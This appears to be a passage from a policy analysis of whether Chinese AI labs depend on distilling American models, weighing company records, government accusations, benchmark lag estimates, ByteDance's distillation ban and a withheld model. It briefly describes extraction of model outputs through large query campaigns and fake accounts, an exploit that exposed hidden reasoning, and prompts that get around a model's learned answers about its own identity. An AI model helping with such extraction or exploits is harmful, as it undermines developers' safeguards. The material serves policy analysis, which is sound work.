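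Anthropic also describes Chinese labs relying on Claude for engineering work, not just for training data. Alibaba used Claude to help build its RL tasks, internal infrastructure and new model designs. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had Claude write its distillation software and supervise training runs. The labs would keep this help during a pause, and it would speed up their own progress, but the help would stop improving until somebody released a better model.

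All the campaigns targeted publicly available models. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. This fits the expectation that withholding a model keeps trailing developers from learning from its output, although Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed.

### Other companies' claims, and how far to trust them

In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of developing code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to The News International. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the memo described this as an effort to "free-ride" on American labs, and that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after the release of R1. Lawfare notes that Google reported a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.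 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House committee that Elon Musk's xAI had made similar accusations.

Separate records from four companies are better evidence than records from one, but the companies compete with the labs they accuse, and some have policies to promote. Anthropic, which supports restricting chip exports, argued in its February post that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for the restrictions. It gave no measurement for the first claim. In September it added that distillation had produced significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, again without figures.

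Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on technical details of the traffic and how closely its timing matched the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. The labs could try to rebut these specific claims, but outsiders can't check them without Anthropic's logs.

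The counts could be wrong in either direction. Helen Toner said in Senate testimony that American companies' efforts to detect misuse of all kinds had met with "mixed success" (Toner 2026), so some copying has probably gone unnoticed. Lambert says that nobody outside the labs knows how much they used other American models. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and such purchases don't show up as traffic from the lab. But some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the division among firms is probably less reliable than the total.

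The records are good evidence that several leading Chinese labs copy from Claude, and that in mid-2026 they were copying far more than Anthropic had known about at the start of the year. The records don't show how much the copying improved the labs' models, because a million exchanges might teach a model a skill it lacked or repeat what it had already learned elsewhere.

### What Chinese researchers have published

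Chinese papers describe their authors' own work, so they don't rely on the word of an accuser with something to gain. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026). It found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies now develop software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

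In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, so that a smaller model could learn to organise such work.

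A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying appeals to teams because they can pay once for an expensive answer to a difficult question, keep it, and train local models on it as often as they like.

The papers show that the practice is common, but most of them are about small models and particular skills. The Shanghai team used 10,750 examples, just over 1% of the number used for R1. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. That is close to the argument that a Western pause would slow China, but they were warning about the future and did not measure the effect.

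*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reviews several dozen Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, many by military researchers. It cites a team at Xidian University that asked OpenAI's InstructGPT each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand. Training on the results "greatly" improved the team's model. Another team, possibly from the Chinese military's Rocket Force, used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in quality between their summaries and GPT-3.5's. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so these experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024 and probably understate current practice.

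The review is weaker where it claims that Chinese researchers try to hide copying. The paper it cites for avoiding detection is about federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. That paper describes using distillation to disguise a model that an attacker had tampered with, which has nothing to do with copying a Western one. Three other citations seem to be mixed up with one another. Cheung's overall verdict is also unclear, since he calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in his summary and "not decisive" in his conclusion.

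### Models that give the wrong name

Some Chinese models have identified themselves as American ones. Cheung describes a study in which a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts that got around the models' learned answers about their origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. The team also ranked models by how strongly they seemed to have been distilled from others. Those two and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus ranked at or near the top.

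This finding is more credible because it comes from a Chinese institution, which had no obvious reason to embarrass Chinese companies. But a model can learn to call itself by the wrong name without anyone meaning to copy. People have posted many of ChatGPT's answers online, and DeepSeek's pre-training data included some of them. A model could also pick up traces of Claude or ChatGPT from another Chinese model that had learned from them. The models' answers about their names are therefore good evidence that text from American models reached them, but weak evidence of how it got there. They are even weaker evidence of how much the models benefited, because a few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model the wrong name.

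Watermarks could be stronger evidence. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's text, and another model can pick it up by training on that text. According to Cheung, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Other researchers could check this if the government published its evidence. They would need to show that the pattern was stronger than public text alone could explain, because a watermark might have come from answers that ordinary users had posted online.

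### Official accusations

The White House made its first formal accusation of copying in April 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). His concession does not cover what Chinese labs could add with their own reinforcement learning.

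In September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the American cybersecurity agency CISA went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and StepFun in a joint advisory. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies believe these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew.

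According to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development of AI. Scale can't establish this, because it doesn't show how much worse a model would be without the copied text. Sophistication is somewhat better evidence, because firms would be unlikely to spend so much effort on something they considered worthless, but it doesn't show that they have no substitute.

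The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. Just Security published a similar argument, with the February disclosures as evidence that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. This is a reasonable objection to treating $5.6 million as the full cost of building such a model, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from copying.

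The agencies say DeepSeek used outputs from American models to help train both V3 and R1. DeepSeek denies that it deliberately added such text in pre-training. Both claims could be true if it used the outputs only at later stages.

### China's replies

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations without discussing particular cases. The embassy in Washington called the April claims "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. After the September advisory, the embassy described talk of distillation as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, and Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said this progress reflected a high level of self-reliance.

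In private, officials took a different line. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. Distillation is a standard technique, and American labs routinely distil their own models, but that doesn't settle whether a company may distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. The legal question hardly matters for predicting the effects of a pause, because a lab gains as much from text it had no right to collect as from text it collected legally.

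Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap models into factories and other businesses, but do not tell companies to distil American ones. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that some developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. A legal scholar at Xiangtan University, whose article Cheung discusses, has proposed that Beijing let Chinese firms distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. The proposal makes sense only if he expects access to foreign models to remain valuable.

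The two sides also disagree, without giving figures, about how much of Chinese AI progress copying explains. The US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

President Trump and Xi Jinping met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, days after Washington announced further restrictions on chip sales. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal were among the threats to the improved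 relations. The dispute over distillation appears unchanged since September.

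## The measured gap between American and Chinese models

To measure how close Chinese labs have come to the frontier, researchers run the same tests on American and Chinese models and express the difference as a lag in months. Most recent estimates fall between four and eight months. Access records show that Chinese labs copied, but they don't measure this gap.

### Looking back and looking forward

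Published lags usually measure how long ago the best models first reached the follower's current level. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek-R1 reached a score that OpenAI's o1-preview had been the first to reach 4.3 months earlier.

A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), forecasts that Chinese models will match Anthropic's withheld Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The forecast extends the trend in Chinese progress, which already includes any gains from copying, so it can't show how fast Chinese labs would improve during a pause.

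Even the backward-looking lag depends on how analysts measure it, because labs release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely get the same score. Counting from the last American model that scored lower overstates the lag, and counting from the first that scored higher understates it. Analysts can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, but this hides sudden jumps.

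Chance also affects the measured gap. The first model to pass a given score has often scored higher than it would on average, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Closed models therefore get more chances to pass early, which makes open models look further behind than they are.

### How the choice of tests changes the lag

No single test can track a lag for long, because models usually approach the top score within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. To combine many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method called item response theory. For each test it estimates a difficulty $d$, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope $a$, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability $\theta$ should then score about

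$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

and the method picks the values that best predict all the scores at once. On Anthropic's version of the index, the science test GPQA has a difficulty just below 130. Claude 3 Opus has a capability close to that, and it scored 50.4%.

Without such a correction, a gap can seem to close only because a test has become too easy. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October 2026 that top Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on LiveBench, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Part of the narrowing is probably real, but a gap measured this way tends to shrink as both models near 100, and it doesn't show how many months behind the Chinese models are. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Tech Jacks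 Solutions quotes as finding that the gap has "effectively closed", also uses percentages.

The measured gap can depend on whether models are allowed to use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the models had to rely on their own knowledge and reasoning, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. When both could search the web and run code, Opus 5 scored 63.6 and the DeepSeek model scored 63.9.

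### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI's seven-month average lag covers 2023 to the end of 2025, a period when every model at the frontier of its index was American. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

Government institutes have reached similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Across nine benchmarks in five areas, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, according to Digital Today. The UK's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models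 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a slightly longer lag for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the frontier on the ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
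| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking tests | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models on dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 |

Three of the rows compare open models with closed ones, but the best open-weight models of 2026 have nearly all been Chinese.

The four-month average lag for open models looks too short. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months. The scores in Epoch AI's table also imply lags longer than four months, even when counted from the first American model that scored at least as high, which gives the minimum lag.

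| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model at that level | Minimum lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |

Epoch AI probably uses a more generous rule to match open and closed models. Its scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is about nine months of progress at the frontier. Much of this uncertainty probably affects all the top models alike, so the gap between two of them is better known than either score.

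Whether the lag is four months or eight makes a large difference for a pause, because in the catch-up model, doubling the lag doubles the time a follower needs to reach the level of a leader that has paused.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical of the reaction. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

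Whether K3 had caught up depends on the test.

| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published | Beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 | under 2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ECI, unofficial estimate | 155.5 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025 | over 7 |

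scaling01 points out that Moonshot's list consists mostly of vision and agentic tests, which make up 24 of the 35. It has no serious maths and nothing on hacking or biology. Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, gives 58% of its index's weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. Those are areas where Chinese labs are strong, and the index takes no account of how hard each test is.

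K3 did well on one private benchmark, which suggests that its strengths don't come only from training for well-known tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1543 on a set of office tasks whose files are kept private, second only to Fable 5's 1574. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

scaling01 worked out the ECI estimate from early results by Epoch AI and Moonshot, before most benchmarks were in. The 90% range runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch AI's scores for American models, the bottom of that range means a lag of about seven months and the top about three. A Chinese model that had truly caught up would therefore be a surprise on this estimate, but a lag of three months would not.

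On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines put Chinese models 2.9 months behind American ones and show them taking the lead in late 2027. On the ECI, the lag is 6.1 months and the trend lines never cross.

K3 did worst at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks built on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These results are preliminary and come from few tests, and the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full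 ability.

### Standings later in 2026

In August, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 at 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between those dates, so the gap grew from 3 points to 18 partly because of real American progress and partly because of the new tests.

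Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, up from the three to six months Mozilla estimated for open models in September. The article's support for the nine-month figure is weak, because it treats Barry's result for hacking as if it covered general ability. The article is still a reason not to extrapolate from July, when many people concluded that the gap had almost closed.

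### What could keep a lag steady

A follower that depends on a leader stays a steady distance behind it, as the catch-up model predicts. But a follower that copied nothing could do the same if its compute grew as fast as the leader's. Suppose that the leader has $K$ times as much compute and that both multiply their compute by $m$ every year. The follower then has the compute that the leader had

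$$\frac{\ln K}{\ln m} \text{ years}$$

ago. With $K = 10$ and $m = 4$, which are illustrative values, that is 1.7 years, or 20 months, and it stays at 20 months for as long as both grow at the same speed.

The measured lag is about seven months instead of 20, which in this example would correspond to a compute gap of 2.2 times instead of ten. The follower must therefore be getting about 4.5 times as much out of its compute as the leader did. Copying could explain this, since Anson Ho guesses that distillation saves several times the compute, but so could good engineering. If this account is right, copying shortens the lag, but Chinese labs keep improving because their compute is growing, and they could continue to improve during a Western pause.

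Ho's view is similar. He guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too, according to Epoch AI. He admits that the training compute gap has grown a little and that data on total budgets are lacking. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has suggested that the capability gap may be widening.

Shared methods could also keep the lag steady. Labs in both countries read the same papers and adopt the same techniques, so a good idea speeds up both. In that case, how much a pause would slow China depends on the share of those ideas that comes from American labs.

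The arrival of reasoning models is a weak test of whether Chinese progress depends on American models. Reasoning models sped up progress at the frontier in late 2024, so Chinese models should have fallen further behind if they were improving independently at a fixed rate. They did not obviously do so, since the minimum lags for late 2025 and early 2026 are close to the long-run average. This is consistent with heavy dependence on American models. But Chinese labs also adopted reasoning, and the lags are equally consistent with that having sped up their own progress.

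Individual labs' rates of improvement don't help much either. On the ECI, scaling01 finds that Zhipu AI gained 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic, excluding Mythos Preview. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot and Zhipu AI have improved faster than American labs since about autumn 2025. That might mark the start of large-scale distillation, but scaling01 doesn't trust that inference because the two labs are the fastest of many and the index rewards skills that are easy to train for.

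People who follow these labs closely tend to give copying some of the credit and talent or scale more, though none of the three cited here measured the shares. The simplest explanation in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* is that Zhipu AI, which released its first GLM model in 2021, is very good at its work. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training raised its score on the Artificial Analysis index by seven points. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story", and that a model of K3's size might be expected to perform about as well. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives most of the credit to talent, infrastructure and resources, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

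### Strong in coding, weak in puzzles

CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones on technical tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, and lag further on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if technical skills are easier to extract from another model's answers. But labs with few chips would also produce it by concentrating on skills that customers pay for. CNAS concludes that outsiders can't distinguish the two explanations without the labs' own data.

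Kimi K3's weakness at hacking has the same two possible explanations. The public versions of American models have safeguards that restrict help with hacking, so a lab that depended on copying them would find few good examples. The lab also may not have made hacking a priority.

Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the American model it allegedly copied, on ten hacking scenarios in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026). Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better than GLM-5.1. The scenarios were based on flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so Zhipu AI could hardly have trained for the test. Lebovic doesn't establish that GLM-5.1 was copied from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's published figures for Zhipu AI cover only June and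 July, after GLM-5.1 came out.

Since 2023, no Chinese model has led overall on the ECI. That record would fit a lab that depends on copying, but also an independent lab with a tenth of the leader's compute. Narrow leads are more informative, because a lab that could only copy might match the best American model in each field but should rarely beat it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in head-to-head votes on building web pages and on a third of the benchmarks Moonshot chose. These wins are modest evidence that Chinese labs can add something of their own, because the votes partly reflect how the pages look and Moonshot could choose favorable benchmarks.

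## What happened when copying was restricted or given up

A steady lag can't show how fast a follower would improve on its own, but an interruption in copying could. In the catch-up model, a follower that loses access to the leader's work immediately slows to the rate it can manage alone, even if the leader keeps improving. Three episodes come close to this. ByteDance barred its researchers from training on rivals' models, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public, and in the autumn of 2026 American companies made the models they sell much harder to copy.

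### ByteDance's rule

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told Seed, the division that builds its models, not to train on other companies' models. Part of the rule was already more than three years old when the news came out in August. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises an account by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous sources. According to Luo, some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a small model in 2023. That April the company began checking how staff used GPT, and the model team then banned GPT's output from its training data. ByteDance later compared samples of its models' answers with GPT's, partly to find out whether the people preparing its data had been using GPT in secret.

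Researchers at Seed reopened the question of distillation at least three times. The first debate followed DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when some of them wanted to add answers from the best American models to Seed's training data. The second came around the end of that year, as American labs installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which export controls kept out of China. Supporters of distillation argued that Seed could save scarce compute by using frontier models to learn which approaches worked, instead of testing them all itself.

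The third debate followed Kimi K3, which came from a much smaller company. This time researchers suggested, as a compromise, that Seed learn only from open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without creating fake accounts. Zhang refused that too. Seed may distil its own models but not a competitor's, whether open or closed.

Comparing Seed before and after the July decision therefore doesn't cleanly show the effect of giving up distillation, because Seed had already gone without closed models' output for three years. According to AI Under Heaven, the 2023 rule covered only closed models, so Seed may have learned from other Chinese labs' open models until this summer. ByteDance has since added technical checks to trace suspected distillation, which suggests that managers did not trust everyone to comply. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely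 on AI distillation* (2026) notes that the first report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

Even so, ByteDance is the best available example of a large Chinese lab that did not rely on American models' output. Anthropic had not accused it by August, and American agencies did not name it in their September advisory. Seed could still read other labs' papers, hire their staff and see what their models could do.

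### Why Zhang refused

LatePost, a Chinese technology outlet, paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation only replicates what Claude can already do. It might let Seed keep closing the gap, but "it will be difficult to truly surpass" the frontier, in AI Under Heaven's translation. He wanted the company to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, and he accepted that Seed would be behind for a while.

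The Information, which broke the story, reported that people close to ByteDance attributed the decision partly to the company's history with the US government over TikTok. If they are right, Zhang's remark about surpassing the frontier may be a justification for a political decision rather than a technical judgement. That would make it weaker evidence that copying can take a company only so far.

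The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* argues that a rule from 2023 can't have been a response to sanctions that Washington first threatened in 2026. That is true, but American politicians had been attacking TikTok for years by 2023, so ByteDance had reason to be careful. Zhang's rejection of the open-weight compromise is better evidence that the ban wasn't a response to American pressure. Training on a Chinese company's freely available model would not obviously anger Washington, and Luo's sources said that TikTok carried "almost zero" weight in the decision. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on Anthropic's latest model, and a lab that trained on K3 might have faced the same accusation.

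Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's managers, gave more technical reasons at a ByteDance event on 3 December (reported by 邓 and 张, 2026, in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*). He conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within months, and that adding a few trillion tokens of distilled data quickly makes a model more capable. A few trillion tokens is roughly as much text as the 180 million messages Anthropic counted might contain.

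Zhu objected that a lab using such data doesn't know how it was made, so it learns nothing about making its own. Good examples copied from elsewhere also hide how well the lab did its pre-training. He expects distillation to lose value anyway, because future models will do more of their thinking in internal states that people can't read.

If Zhu is right, copying speeds up a lab now but slows the progress it can make on its own, and the labs that copied most would struggle longest in a pause. He offered no measurements, and he was defending his company's policy.

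### How Seed has done without it

In ByteDance's own tests, Seed2.0 Pro, which it released in February 2026, scored close to the leading American models of the previous autumn. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*.

| Coding test | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 60.2 |
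| SWE-Lancer | 49.4 | 44.3 | 48.9 | 56.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.5 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| Multi-SWE-Bench | 45.2 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.9 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 55.4 |

Seed2.0 Pro was roughly level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was about three months older, and behind Claude Opus 4.5 on every test. It did better at maths, scoring 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad. ByteDance chose and ran these tests, though it also admitted that the model made up more facts and knew less about obscure subjects than its Western competitors. Taken at face value, the scores put Seed no further behind than Chinese labs usually are.

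Other Chinese labs then pulled ahead of ByteDance. The Next Web reports that ByteDance's coding model and programming tool have performed worse than Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Moonshot's K2, a comparison that predates Kimi K3. In November, 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* described Seed as clearly behind Moonshot and Zhipu AI in coding and agentic work. Zhu acknowledged in December that an obvious gap to OpenAI and Anthropic remained. None of these remarks quantifies the gap, so they can't show whether it has widened since July.

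According to 钛媒体, Zhang told staff that ByteDance would draw level with the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Because that frontier keeps moving, Seed would have to catch up by improving faster than the American labs without copying their output. A Western pause would make this easier.

It is hard to say how much of Seed's lag comes from refusing to distil. According to United Daily News, employees told The Information that people inside the company see the refusal as one reason. ByteDance's wealth makes this more plausible. Bloomberg reported in May that managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion this year and $100 billion next year, far more than Moonshot has. If a much poorer lab can build a better model, it may be because copying helps a great deal.

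But Seed had other problems. 钛媒体 describes separate teams for text, code, vision and reasoning, each with its own data and training staff, that duplicated one another's work. ByteDance merged many of them in August. Zhang also said that Seed had less pre-training data than the leading foreign companies. Not copying may have caused some of that shortage. ITBear's *字节Seed管理层谈不蒸馏* (2026) reports an industry guess that frontier labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them written by models, and that producing 100 trillion usable tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion. A lab that won't use rivals' text has to pay to generate all of that text itself.

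AI Under Heaven takes Zhang's ban as a sign that Chinese AI still depends on American innovation, and concludes that an American slowdown "may be no bad thing". But the ban is also a reason to doubt that conclusion. ByteDance can tolerate being behind, because its other businesses bring in money and its Doubao chatbot had 345 million monthly users in March. A Western pause would hardly slow its training, since Seed has already given up the most direct form of copying. If other wealthy Chinese companies followed its example, a pause would slow China less than it would have in early 2026.

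### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its staff had been using a version since 24 February. Chinese labs couldn't query the model, so the time they take to match it might show how well they do when they can't copy a model's outputs.

Mythos Preview has no official ECI score. scaling01 estimates it at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166, and has extended the trends of Chinese models to project when they will reach that score.

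| Trend extended | Reaches 161 on | Months after launch | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7 November to 22 February |
| Zhipu AI | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 24 October to 21 April |
| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 28 December to 18 June |

The rows are inconsistent. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so the best Chinese model can't reach a level later than Moonshot's does. Either the Moonshot line is too steep or the national line is too flat.

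In early December the central dates were still ahead, so it was too early to judge the forecast. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 in July, 5.5 points short of the forecast's target. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was still well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, but Fable 5.2 is newer than Mythos Preview and the index measures different skills.

For comparison, Chinese labs could query OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 nine months after o3's April 2025 release, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 after eight months. If scaling01's estimate for K3 is right, it passed Gemini 3 Pro after eight months as well. The forecast for Mythos Preview is similar, at eight to nine months, but it only extends earlier trends, so it doesn't show that withholding the model made no difference.

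If a Chinese lab reaches 161 on schedule, it will still have had help from Western models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI scores it at 160. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, other labs could learn indirectly from Mythos Preview through Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only a few points weaker, also went on sale in the spring. Chinese labs therefore had no model of this strength to learn from for only a few weeks, which is too short to show much about whether they depend on copying.

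The newsletter Interconnected (not Interconnects) predicted that delaying or restricting the release of models like Mythos would set China back only temporarily. It argued that independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot copy because they lack good data, and that China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay software engineers and consultants to write training examples. It expected market demand to solve this problem, and labs inside large companies to suffer least because they have data from their other products.

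Part of that account now looks weaker, because Anthropic later attributed most of the exchanges it counted to Alibaba, one of the large companies that supposedly had less need to copy. But a company can use Claude without needing it, and Alibaba might replace it more easily than Moonshot could.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

In August 2026 an exploit came to light that let Chinese firms read the reasoning that American companies hide. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close it and stepped up their detection of distillation, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic also began charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. The company says the measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though the reduction may not last, and might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue.

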